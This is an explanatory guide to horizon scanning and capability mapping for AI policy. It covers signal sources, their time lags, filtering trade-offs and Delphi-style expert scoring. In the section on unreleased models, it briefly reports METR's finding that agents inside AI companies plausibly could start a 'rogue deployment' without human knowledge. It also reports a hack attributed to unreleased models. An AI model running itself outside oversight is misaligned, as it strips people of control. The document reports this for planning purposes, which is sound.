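# Horizon scanning and opportunity analysis for uncertain AI progress

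## What horizon scanning and capability mapping are

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may bring threats or opportunities. Governments use it to notice a development while they still have time to prepare. For artificial intelligence, they often add two exercises. In capability mapping, analysts set out the levels of capability that AI systems could plausibly reach by a given year, from lowest to highest. In opportunity analysis, they work out which benefits each level would make possible, for whom and under what conditions. Two recent public examples of such work are the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026).

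### Narrow and wide meanings

People use "horizon scanning" in two senses, as Habegger pointed out in *Horizon Scanning in Government* (2009). In the narrow sense, it is a tool for gathering information about emerging issues. In the wide sense, it means foresight as a whole, the methods that organisations use to prepare for an uncertain long-term future.

*Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) reproduces the European Commission's narrow definition of horizon scanning. Scanners look for early signals, trends, persistent problems and "wild cards" (unlikely events with large effects), either across all fields or within a chosen one, and filter the results against a set of criteria. Cuhls, a foresight researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, argues that scanning only supplies information. She places it in the first step of a four-step cycle: gather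 intelligence, make sense of it, select priorities, and implement. She concedes that no evidence ties this cycle to better results and that most exercises in practice leave out parts of it. The narrow definition is still the more useful one, because a department that has compiled a list of trends can easily believe it has "done foresight" when three of the four steps remain.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) make roughly the same distinction in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, where choosing which issues to act on typically comes after the scan and uses other tools. They also separate exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which follows a known issue and looks for evidence that it is emerging. AI calls for both. An exploratory scan might pick up the first paper on an unfamiliar training method, while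 an issue-centred scan might include a regular count of job adverts for junior programmers.

UK officials use a definition from Sir Jon Day's 2013 review, which the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) repeats. This definition adds the condition that scanning concerns threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". That condition fits AI badly because AI progresses quickly, as discussed below.

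### From business to government

The practice began in companies. In 1967 the management scholar Francis Aguilar published field research on how managers learn about the world outside their firm, an activity that business scholars call environmental scanning. *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning* (Choo, 2001) defines it as acquiring and using information about external events, trends and relationships that would help managers plan. It includes both looking at information, such as happening to notice an angry customer, and looking for it, such as through a formal market study.

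Choo also collected studies of whether scanning improves company performance. In one, Newgren and colleagues compared 28 US corporations that scanned with 22 that did not, and found that the scanners had higher share prices relative to earnings between 1975 and 1980. The comparison cannot show whether scanning caused the difference, because healthy companies can more easily afford a scanning unit. In Choo's view, scanning alone is not enough, and managers also have to use the information in their planning.

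The oil crisis of the 1970s changed what people wanted from scanning. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, observed that most of the firms it surprised had modern forecasting and planning systems, although commentators had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of such systems. He proposed that firms pay attention to weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may become important. People learn about a coming change in stages. They first sense that some disruption is possible, then identify its source, and only later understand its nature, gravity and timing, by which point a firm has little time left to act.

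Researchers define "weak signal" in many different ways. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found 68 that described the term, with no single description occurring more than five times. They grouped keywords from the descriptions statistically and concluded that "weak" means distant from the observer's frame of reference. On this view, whether a signal is weak depends on who sees it. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw a video of the first iPhone in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient because he did not know about the subscription model through which people would get it. Similarly, a piece of AI news can be old to an engineer at an AI company and meaningless to an official who plans pensions, which is a good reason to include people from different backgrounds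 in the scanning.

The iPhone story benefits from hindsight, though. For every signal that someone wrongly dismissed, there are others that deserved to be dismissed. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, explain that one odd item in noisy data rarely justifies an alarm, and a very odd one makes people suspect the data.

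Governments set up their own units for this work over the following decades. Finland's parliament created a Committee for the Future in 1993. According to the think tank Demos Helsinki, the government has since submitted a report on the future to parliament in every electoral term. The UK opened a Horizon Scanning Centre in 2005 and merged it with a Cabinet Office secretariat in March 2014 to form a joint team. The Cabinet Office's *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme Team* (2014) describes the team's purpose as helping government make informed long-term decisions. Habegger, who compared the British, Singaporean and Dutch programmes, found that such units need strong backing from senior policymakers because their job is to bring in ideas that may contradict what departments already believe.

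### Five AI terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a system can stop being frontier AI without changing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a system, usually counted in arithmetic operations.

Training an AI system produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's permission. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human help. For instance, an agent asked to fix a fault in a program may read the code, change it, run it, look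 at the error message and try again.

### A scan, a forecast, a range and a scenario

Agents that do long software jobs make a convenient example, because each of the four products treats them differently.

A **scan** records what might be changing and why it might matter. For example, a scanner in March 2024 could have noted that frontier models working on their own succeeded around half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. Researchers call this task length the models' task time horizon. By February 2026, it had reached 12 hours, according to figures from the testing organisation METR cited by the Government Office for Science.

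A **forecast** is an estimate of how likely something is to happen by a given date. For example, a forecaster might ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or about 160 hours, which is a little under four doublings from 12 hours. The UK report gives seven months per doubling as the general pace, which puts the date in spring 2028. But its own two data points imply a doubling about every three months, which puts the date in early 2027. The forecaster has to weigh the two and commit to a statement that anyone can later check against what happened, such as "a 70 per cent chance by the end of 2027" (the number is only illustrative).

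A **capability range** describes how far AI capabilities could advance, without assigning probabilities. For 2030, the UK range runs from agents that complete jobs that take several days in software and similar fields to agents that pursue goals over any length of time. The low end is not far above what METR had already measured in February 2026.

A **scenario** is a coherent account of what the world would look like in one plausible future, used to test plans. It has to describe much more than the level of AI capability. Two of the UK scenarios assume the same AI progress, but in one people stay involved in most tasks, and in the other firms displace them.

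Problems arise when readers mistake one product for another. The most common mistake is probably to treat the middle of a range as the likely outcome, although nobody has estimated its likelihood. The Government Office for Science explicitly leaves the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope. Anyone who bases a budget or a staffing plan on "the central scenario" is therefore treating a range as a forecast.

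### Risk and deep uncertainty

Forecasting suits risk, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be estimated. A motor insurer, for example, cannot tell which driver will crash, but it knows what a crash is and has decades of claims to count. Under deep uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, so forecasting alone is not enough.

*The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) points out that most forecasting models project past trends on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable as the world changes. In AI, for example, the UK report says that developers made progress until mid-2024 mainly by putting more data and compute into the first large stage of training. Since then, the biggest gains have come from later stages, including training models to work through a problem before they answer. Even an analyst's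 excellent model of the first process might have left out the second. The toolkit's alternative is to picture the future as a cone, with current trends along the middle and a range of plausible futures that widens with distance from the present.

The UK scenario report goes further and holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting data or calculating probabilities. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a test can settle whether an agent can do a given job, and people do make useful forecasts about AI. It does hold for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Leaving an outcome off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero, yet the list still looks complete because the remaining probabilities add up to 100 per cent. This is a reason to be suspicious of a table of AI futures with no row for "something else".

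### Two names without a standard method

The terms "capability-range mapping" and "opportunity analysis" refer to practices that have several versions. Neither is one of the twelve tools described in the Government Office for Science toolkit.

Anyone who maps capability has to decide how to describe it and where to put the ends of the range. The UK office described three trajectories in prose, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. The OECD has four, including one in which progress stalls, and bases them on its own capability indicators, which are scales for rating AI performance with a description of each level. A planner who takes the bottom of the range as the cautious case will therefore plan for a slowdown if using the UK range and a stall if using the OECD's.

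Opportunity analysis varies even more. The closest method in the toolkit is a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. According to its instructions, groups tend to spend too much time on the threats. Another approach starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would lead there. These approaches can give different answers from the same evidence, so readers can learn very little from the term "opportunity analysis" alone about how analysts reached their conclusions.

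### Why AI is hard to scan

The toolkit advises teams to look 10 or 20 years ahead, or more, and ideally to allow three to six months for a survey of experts in several rounds. At the pace METR measured between 2024 and 2026, the task time horizon would double once or twice during such a survey. Its rise from four minutes to 12 hours took well under one parliamentary term, the period that the Day definition leaves out. A scan is out of date when the items it lists as "emerging" are already in products that people use. Publication adds further delay. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

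AI abilities are also uneven, or "jagged", as the Government Office for Science puts it. Systems pass professional exams in law and medicine but still fail persistently at other things. An exam result is fair evidence of a human candidate's wider competence but much poorer evidence of an AI system's. A silly mistake may also reveal little about what the system can do elsewhere. Scanners do better to record the exact task, the success rate and the conditions than to write that AI is now "as good as a lawyer". The 12-hour figure comes from software tasks at partial reliability, and the UK report warns against assuming equal autonomy in other work.

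Wintle and colleagues note that online scanning also misses content that is behind paywalls, on internal networks, or commercially or politically sensitive. This problem is one of several in conservation, their own field, but it is central in frontier AI because a few large companies build the leading systems and can study them before anyone outside has access. Governments have responded in part by doing their own testing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the institute as a way to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". Even with such a body, a lack of public signals is only weak evidence that nothing is happening.

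### The order of work

1. Set the scope and collect signals.
2. Score the signals and choose which to pursue.
3. Set the capability range for the chosen year.
4. Build scenarios from capability and the other main uncertainties.
5. Analyse the opportunities and risks across the range.
6. Use the results to test and change policy.
7. Check the range against events, and revise it.

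## Setting the scope and collecting signals about AI

### The decision, the period and the boundary

A scan starts from a decision someone has to make. For example, a skills ministry might have to decide by spring 2028 whether to expand a training scheme for junior programmers. Its scanners would then know to collect evidence on roughly three things: how well agents write and repair software, what firms pay for them, and whether employers still hire beginners. Scanners told only to "look at AI" have no grounds for leaving anything out. The Government Office for Science advises teams to agree a scoping question first and to plan how they will use the findings, because scanners are easily sidetracked. A team can check for this by picking items from its collection and asking which option each one favours. If nobody can say for most of them, the team has drifted from the decision.

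Miles and colleagues hold that people have to do this step themselves because it involves choosing between values and interests, and that a chatbot can at most supply background material. They also point out that a scan's purpose determines its budget, whom the scanners report to and whether they need a channel for urgent news. A team that scans AI probably needs one, because news that a model can now do the work a policy is about shouldn't wait for a quarterly report.

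Some scans serve many decisions at once. The Government Office for Science wrote its AI scenarios for policymakers in general, so it covered security, geopolitics, the economy and society up to 2030. Because the scenarios are so broad, each department still has to work out which parts are relevant to its own plans.

The foresight period should last as long as the decision's consequences. If the ministry's course takes two years and graduates need several more years of work to make it worthwhile, a scan that ends in 2028 is too short.

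Scanners also need different sources depending on how far a development is from use. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Innovation Observatory, a health-technology scanning centre at Newcastle University, chooses its sources. Its analysts read patents, press releases, funding calls and registers of early clinical trials for ideas still far from use, and can draw on peer-reviewed studies and regulators' documents for treatments close to approval. Medicine moves slowly enough for this better evidence to arrive before most patients get the product. AI products often come out before such evidence is available, so scanners who wait for peer review will mostly find developments that are already in use.

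A scan with a wider subject will miss less but is harder to finish. In the Government Office for Science's example, a study of the future of the car will probably miss changes that a study of mobility would catch. For the ministry, "AI coding tools" is too narrow, since interest rates might lead firms to stop hiring beginners, or the need to check what agents write might lead them to start again. "The future of work" is too wide, while "how firms will get software written" is about right.

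To keep the search broad within that boundary, scanners commonly sort items under the six PESTLE headings: political, economic, social, technological, legislative and environmental. Counting the items under each heading shows whether one dominates. AI scans are especially prone to an excess of technology items, because developers usually publish test scores with a new model, whereas a change such as school-leavers losing interest in computing degrees isn't announced. If three-quarters of the ministry's items are about technology, it can assign scanners to the neglected headings, where they might find a union agreement on AI (social), a new limit on chip exports (political) or a shortage of power for data centres (environmental).

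### What AI sources show, and how late

CFG, a Brussels think tank that writes AI scenarios, uses different sources for different questions. It uses the research group Epoch AI for the growth of AI systems, the analysts SemiAnalysis for hardware, Stanford's AI Index for effects on society, and the International AI Safety Report for risks. Scanners also need to know how long each kind of source takes to reach them after an event. The table compares five kinds, including preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, and system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it.

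| Source | What scanners learn from it | How late it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and compute data | How much computing developers plan to use | Early: chips and buildings come before the models | Measures expectations, not ability |
| Preprints | New methods and results | Weeks to over a year after the work | Companies can withhold their best results |
| System cards | The developer's own test results | Usually the day of release | The seller chooses what to publish |
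| Independent tests | Performance on tests that the seller did not choose | Months, for readers without inside access | Few testers, with limited time and access |
| Incident reports | What goes wrong in real use | After the harm and after disclosure | Counts depend on who reports |

Spending is the earliest sign of AI progress, but it is ambiguous. A company might use a large new data centre to train a disappointing model or to serve more customers with an old one.

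The paper by Schmidt and colleagues shows how long a preprint can take. They ran their first experiments between June and December 2024 and updated part of the work in 2026. One of their two language models, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024. The delay does little harm to their argument about scanning, but a reader who took the results as the state of the art in language models would be well over a year behind.

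The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that for two years AISI shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The government published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, rising to over 40 per cent by mid-2025. Outsiders therefore waited about two years for the earliest of these results and at least two months for the latest.

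AISI asks readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It also says it may underestimate what the models can do, because it often cannot give them extra training, limits how much computing they use, and does not always build the best supporting software. Scanners should therefore treat its scores as a lower bound on what models can do in tests, but not on how useful they are at work, where cost, delay and awkward old computer systems also matter.

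Even careful measurements go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its internal estimate as of February 2026 as 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Task length nearly triples in a year at the eight-month rate and grows almost sixfold at the 4.7-month rate. A ministry that copied the eight-month figure from the December report into its plans would have had an outdated number within about ten weeks, and would not have known until AISI published the new one.

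Incident reports usually arrive later than other signals, because something has to go wrong, somebody has to notice and the company has to disclose it. A rising count may mean more failures, more users or better reporting. The reports are still worth collecting because they record what AI systems do outside tests.

### Hype, vendor interest and English

Hype makes small advances look large, and news stories often drop the conditions under which a result holds. Scanners can correct for this by checking the original result before recording anything. They can also favour commentators who grade their own predictions. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is a widely read annual review in which Benaich makes predictions each year and later grades them, so readers can judge his track record.

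Benaich also discloses that he has been investing since 2013 in companies that build and apply AI. This doesn't make him wrong, but a scanner should record the interest next to his claim. Before the ministry acts on a claim, it should look for confirmation from somebody who gains nothing if the claim is true. Such interests are not always obvious, as when a developer's warning that its new model is dangerously capable also promotes the model to investors.

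Overreliance on English-language sources is harder to notice, because the missing items never appear. When AISI picked open-weight models that might lead in cyber capability, it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers. They trailed closed models by less than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. A team that reads only English is likely to hear of such models late and second-hand. The Government Office for Science suggests following the English-language accounts of foreign newspapers and scientists. This takes little effort, but the team sees only what those people choose to tell foreigners. A better remedy is to give at least one scanner who reads Chinese a fixed share of the weekly records. Machine translation is the second-best option.

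New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that scanners' biases can lead them to leave out important information. The usual advice is to include an item when in doubt, though this produces more false alarms.

### Unreleased models

Public sources are weakest on models that companies have built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They told Mills that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones.

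The sources are anonymous, and employees who fear a release have a reason to stress how powerful a model is. But some of the evidence is public. Mills notes that one of Anthropic's mathematicians has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, produced with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denies the gap between its internal and public models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Mills gives no figure for the gap, so a scanner can record that it exists but not how many months long it is.

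This is probably a minor problem for the ministry, because firms can replace junior programmers only with models that they can get. It is a much bigger problem for a security department. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself, and Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to unreleased models. People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do, scanners will learn less and less about the frontier from new releases.

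Some outsiders get access to AI companies' internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers examined the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies use them. They concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. A search of news or preprints would not have found this. AISI also sometimes tests models before release. Both METR and AISI depend on the companies for access, and METR's account ends in June 2026, five months before Mills's.

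A team without such access can at least keep separate entries for the best public model and the best model it has reason to think exists. The entry for the internal model will often be "unknown", which is better than copying the public model's score. Indirect signs of a stronger internal model include a scientific result that a company credits to an unnamed model, an unexplained launch delay, and an incident involving a model that isn't publicly available. If new releases keep surprising the team, it has probably been tracking released products rather than the capabilities of the best existing models.

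### The record and the rhythm

For each signal, the scanner fills in a short record. The UK government's template, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), has fields for the scanning question, the topic, the date, the submitter, the PESTLE category, a description, sources and keywords. The scanner also notes when the impact might come and rates its scale and certainty from 1 to 5. These ratings are first impressions, which an expert panel can later revise.

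The template needs some changes for AI. Its sample time horizons are "next 5 years" and "10+ years", which would put nearly every AI signal in the same category. It also has no field for test conditions. AISI includes these conditions in its claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per task, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's own set. The exact model version also matters. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had completed it before. An AI record should therefore include the model version, the task, the success rate, the test limits, the dates of the test and publication, whether the model is public, and who gains from the claim.

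The Government Office for Science suggests that each scanner write one such record a week, which gives a team of ten people 60 in six weeks, after which the team can stop or carry on. DPMC recommends open-ended scanning because it keeps the information fresh, and this seems clearly right for AI because test results age so quickly. A team can add records every week and review the whole collection every quarter, with an extra review after a major release. Teams can save time by reusing other people's published scans, but a "scan of scans" is out of date from the start.

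### Software and language models as scanning tools

Software can take over some of the searching and reading. Schmidt and colleagues built two open-source tools for the Innovation Observatory, one to collect news and one to sort it.

The collecting tool, SCANAR, runs a list of search queries through Google News and fetches up to 100 articles per query. It merges duplicates and ranks the articles by how high Google placed them, then by how many queries found them. It keeps everything in a spreadsheet. Before SCANAR, analysts ran the queries one at a time and copied down only the articles they judged relevant, so nobody could later check what they had passed over.

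To use the sorting tool, AIDOC, the analyst first marks at least three relevant items. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program moves the texts closest to the marked ones to the top. The analyst reads from the top and marks more items, and the program sorts again. In the fullest version, a conventional classifier that learns from both accepted and rejected items does every fifth sort, and a language model gives each item a yes or no that counts towards its place in the list.

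To test AIDOC, researchers replayed 12 datasets from finished health scans, in which an analyst had already judged every item, and four from literature reviews. They repeated each one 15 times from random starting points. With the fullest version, analysts could in theory have skipped about 65 per cent of the reading and still found 95 per cent of the relevant items. On a stricter measure, which deducts what they would save by stopping early in a randomly ordered list, the average was 50 per cent. Even that saving is hard to achieve in a live scan, because nobody knows how many relevant items remain and therefore when to stop. When the researchers added a statistical rule for stopping safely, the saving fell to 20 per cent.

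On a set of clinical trial records, AIDOC did no better than a random order, because analysts had needed outside information on rare diseases to judge them. It did equally badly on news about quantum technology until the researchers added the language model, which raised the saving to 29 per cent. Removing articles about distant, speculative uses raised it to 50 per cent. So the software performed worst on early, vague items, which a horizon scan is meant to find. Schmidt and colleagues used small language models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But any filter that looks for texts like those already on the list will tend to rank a new kind of signal low.

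Foresight practitioners report similar limits. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint paper by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, presents a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60 per cent of those users applied it to horizon scanning. Most of them used it for simple research tasks, which it sped up by about 10 to 15 per cent. The survey measured working speed, while Schmidt and colleagues counted unread items, but the gain is much closer to the 20 per cent they got with a safe stopping rule than to their 65 per cent. The respondents came from the foresight networks of the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation, so they may well be keener on new methods than the average official.

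The most common reservation about AI tools in the World Economic Forum survey, at 30 per cent, was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output. In April 2024, for example, Miles and colleagues asked the chatbot Copilot for types of weak signal of a disease outbreak, then for signals that an outbreak would spread further, and got practically the same answer. A further 10 per cent of the reservations concerned bias, including dependence on English-language, Western and historical data. A team that has hired someone who reads Chinese to correct this bias in its sources could therefore reintroduce it through its software. Security rules can also stop officials from putting confidential documents into these tools.

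### Hits and false alarms

When few items matter, a filter, whether a program or an analyst, can return mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a month's search returns 2,000 items, of which 20 matter. The filter catches 80 per cent of the items that matter, or 16, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 1,980, or 99. The team receives 115 items, of which only about one in seven matters.

A filter's recall is the share of important items it catches, here 80 per cent. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are important, here 16 out of 115, or 14 per cent. Most filters score each item and flag everything above a threshold, so the team can move the threshold to raise one measure, but this lowers the other. The strict and loose settings below are also invented.

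| Threshold | Recall | Rest wrongly flagged | Hits | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | about 20 | 33% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 16 | 4 | 99 | 14% |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 19 | 1 | 396 | 5% |

Moving from the middle to the loose setting gains three signals and adds 297 false alarms, or 99 for each extra signal. At five minutes an item, the team's reading time rises from just under 10 hours to about 35. The extra time is well spent if one of the three signals would have changed a large budget, but not if the team would have heard about all three from the news a week later. The right threshold therefore depends on the decision, and a security department should usually set it lower than the skills ministry.

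Precision is poor mainly because important items are rare. If 200 of the 2,000 items mattered, the middle setting would produce 160 hits and 90 false alarms, so nearly two in three flagged items would be worth reading. In most of the finished health scans that Schmidt and colleagues replayed, between 8 and 23 per cent of the items were relevant, compared with 1 per cent in the original example. A filter that does well on such a collection may be less precise on the open web.

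Reviewers notice false alarms because they have to read them, but missed signals stay in the rejected pile, where a random check will rarely find them. At the middle setting, the pile holds 1,885 items, of which four matter, so a random sample of 100 would miss all four about 80 per cent of the time. A better check is to mix a few dozen old items that turned out to be important into the filter's input and count how many it catches. Some of these should be items that looked odd or trivial when they first appeared, since a filter is most likely to miss those.

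## Scoring signals with expert panels

A scanning team collects far more signals in a few weeks than a minister will read about. Choosing among them requires judging how much each would matter if it grew. Data rarely settles that, so many teams ask a panel of experts to score the signals. The panel mostly scores what scanners have already found, so any bias in the scanners' sources carries over into the scores.

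### The Delphi method

Many panels use some version of the Delphi method, which began in the late 1940s at RAND, a US research organisation. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define it by four features. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, and they do so in more than one round. Between rounds, an organiser tells them how the others answered. At the end, the organiser takes the mean or median of the individual answers as the group's answer, so the panel doesn't have to negotiate one.

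These rules guard against problems that arise in meetings. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how groups follow a charismatic speaker over a better-informed one, how people hide doubts to protect their reputations, and how discussion drifts towards what everybody already knows. Anonymous answers let a junior official contradict a famous professor and let the professor back down without losing face.

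Conservation scientists coordinated from Cambridge have adapted Delphi to pick out new issues, and they have run a scan every year since 2009. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel from varied fields.
2. Each panellist submits two to five issues, which the organisers merge into a long list.
3. Everyone scores the long list privately.
4. The organisers share the anonymous results and a short list of the top scorers.
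5. Panellists each investigate a few issues, and then the panel discusses all of them.
6. Everyone privately scores the short list again.
7. The organisers publish the issues that come out on top.

In Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, 26 people cut 96 issues to 35 and then to 15. In Kemp, Adam and colleagues' *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020), 38 people used a similar method to cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. Both panels are larger than the 5 to 20 experts that Rowe and Wright recommend. In the experiments Rowe and Wright review, groups of 3 to 11 people showed no clear difference in accuracy, so the extra people probably help more with finding issues than with scoring them.

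### Choosing the panel

According to Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, neither years of experience nor the recommendation of peers reliably predicts how good someone's judgement is under uncertainty, so the most eminent people won't necessarily make the best panel. Regular feedback matters more. Weather forecasters are very accurate, partly because they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody can get such quick feedback on forecasts about AI in 2035.

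Experts also lose much of their advantage outside their own specialism. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, a panel from a computing company and a panel of naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. Each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on the others. This is a problem for AI because most signals cross several fields. A machine-learning researcher may be able to judge whether agents will soon handle a week-long software job, but has no special insight into whether firms will then stop hiring beginners. The skills ministry's panel therefore also needs labour economists, employers and perhaps a few programmers in their first jobs.

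Varied job titles don't help much if panellists share the same assumptions. Averaging their scores cancels out much of the error when they err in different directions, but a shared error stays in the average and looks more trustworthy because everybody agrees. Recruiting through personal contacts makes shared assumptions more likely. Kemp and colleagues had six recruiters, who looked for a balance of fields and gave half the places to newcomers, but the panel still had too few people from industry and government.

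Sutherland and colleagues gathered ideas from a wider group of about 700 people. They found that two of the submitted issues had come from generative AI and gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Still, if panellists all consult the same chatbot, they are no longer independent, and an organiser may not notice.

### Scoring, discussing and scoring again

Both panels scored issues out of 1,000. People use such a scale differently, so Kemp and colleagues converted each score to a z-score by subtracting the panellist's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's scores vary. Suppose two panellists both average 500 and both give an issue 600. If their standard deviations are 50 and 250, the first panellist's z-score is 2, which is strong support, while the second's is only 0.4. Sutherland and colleagues used ranks instead, which are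 simpler but don't show whether the top issue was far ahead of the next one.

Anchoring can distort this step, because people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. If a form asks whether the task time horizon will exceed 40 hours by 2028, later estimates will tend to cluster around 40, so the organisers should ask for the estimate before the threshold question. Scorers also get tired, so the 2026 conservation panel received the list in three orders to keep the same issues from always coming last.

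Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland have found that panels asked for novel issues tend to favour well-known ones. To counter this, they ask all panellists whether they have heard of each issue. In the 2026 conservation scan, an issue failed this test if more than 55 per cent of the panel had heard of it. On average, 69 per cent of the bioengineering panel had heard of each issue on its final list, and at least half of that list would have failed the conservation test. Novelty matters less for the ministry, because a change that everyone has heard of can still ruin a training scheme. The ministry could record how familiar each signal is without marking down the familiar ones.

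People start deferring to each other again once discussion begins. To limit this, Kemp and colleagues kept the proposer of an issue silent until three others had spoken. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and two devil's advocates argued against the prevailing view without the others knowing their role. Discussing 41 issues for about ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours.

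The rankings changed a lot between rounds. Of the final 20 bioengineering issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first round, which Kemp and colleagues take as a sign that discussion was effective. But 21 of the 41 short-listed issues started outside the top 20, so a second ranking unrelated to the first would have put about ten of them on the final list. Either the panel learned a great deal in those seven hours or the scores were very noisy. The group had also changed, since 13 of the 38 first-round scorers missed the workshop. In any case, the first round looks like a poor basis for discarding issues just below the cut. The 2026 conservation scan let panellists argue for keeping a low-ranked issue, which is an easy safeguard to add.

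### What an average hides

In an invented example, nine panellists score two signals from 0 to 100 for their importance to the ministry's decision. Signal A is that employers have begun to test whether applicants can check AI-written code. Signal B is that several software firms have stopped hiring beginners.

| Signal | Individual scores | Median | Mean | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
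| A | 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65 | 60 | 60 | 57.5 to 62.5 |
| B | 10, 25, 35, 40, 60, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 60 | 60 | 30 to 92.5 |

The panel agrees that A is moderately important, but only one panellist in nine thinks B is moderately important. If the ministry pursues only signals that score above 70, it will drop both, even though four panellists gave B at least 90.

The organiser now has to find out why the scores for B differ. Some panellists may know facts that others don't, for example that the firms have moved their junior jobs abroad. Some may have scored how much the change would matter if it spread, while others marked it down as unlikely. Discussion can usually resolve both differences. Panellists may also disagree about how much the ministry owes to young programmers, which is for the minister to decide. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when people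 have sound reasons to differ. If the panel is still split on B after the second round, the ministry should report the split. A simple rule would be to discuss every signal whose middle half of scores spans more than 30 points, whatever the median.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland suggest measuring agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. If *m* panellists rank *n* signals without ties, the organiser adds up the ranks that each signal received. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, and

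W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when the totals are all equal. It describes the whole list, so a panel can have a high W and still disagree sharply about one signal. The team also needs the spread of scores for each signal.

The choice of average also affects how signals rank. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* used mean ranks, while the 2026 scan used medians. A median stops one enthusiast from lifting a pet issue, but it also hides strong support from a well-informed minority. If three panellists give an early signal 95 and six give it 30, the mean is about 52 but the median is 30, even though those three may be the only panellists who have seen the signal.

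From 2016 to 2019, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) ran a project to map potential AI breakthroughs and their social consequences. CFI looked for the areas where people disagreed most and tried to resolve those disagreements by engaging AI "skeptics". It also brought in historians, ecologists, lawyers and industry representatives, among others. Ranking signals by average score favours those that nearly everyone rates fairly highly, whereas CFI started with the areas of most disagreement, where an average is least informative. People also disagree about trivial things, so a team has to measure importance separately.

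### Importance and uncertainty

Separate scores let a team identify the critical uncertainties, which are the factors that matter greatly and whose outcomes are uncertain. The team places each factor in a grid, filled here with invented examples for the ministry.

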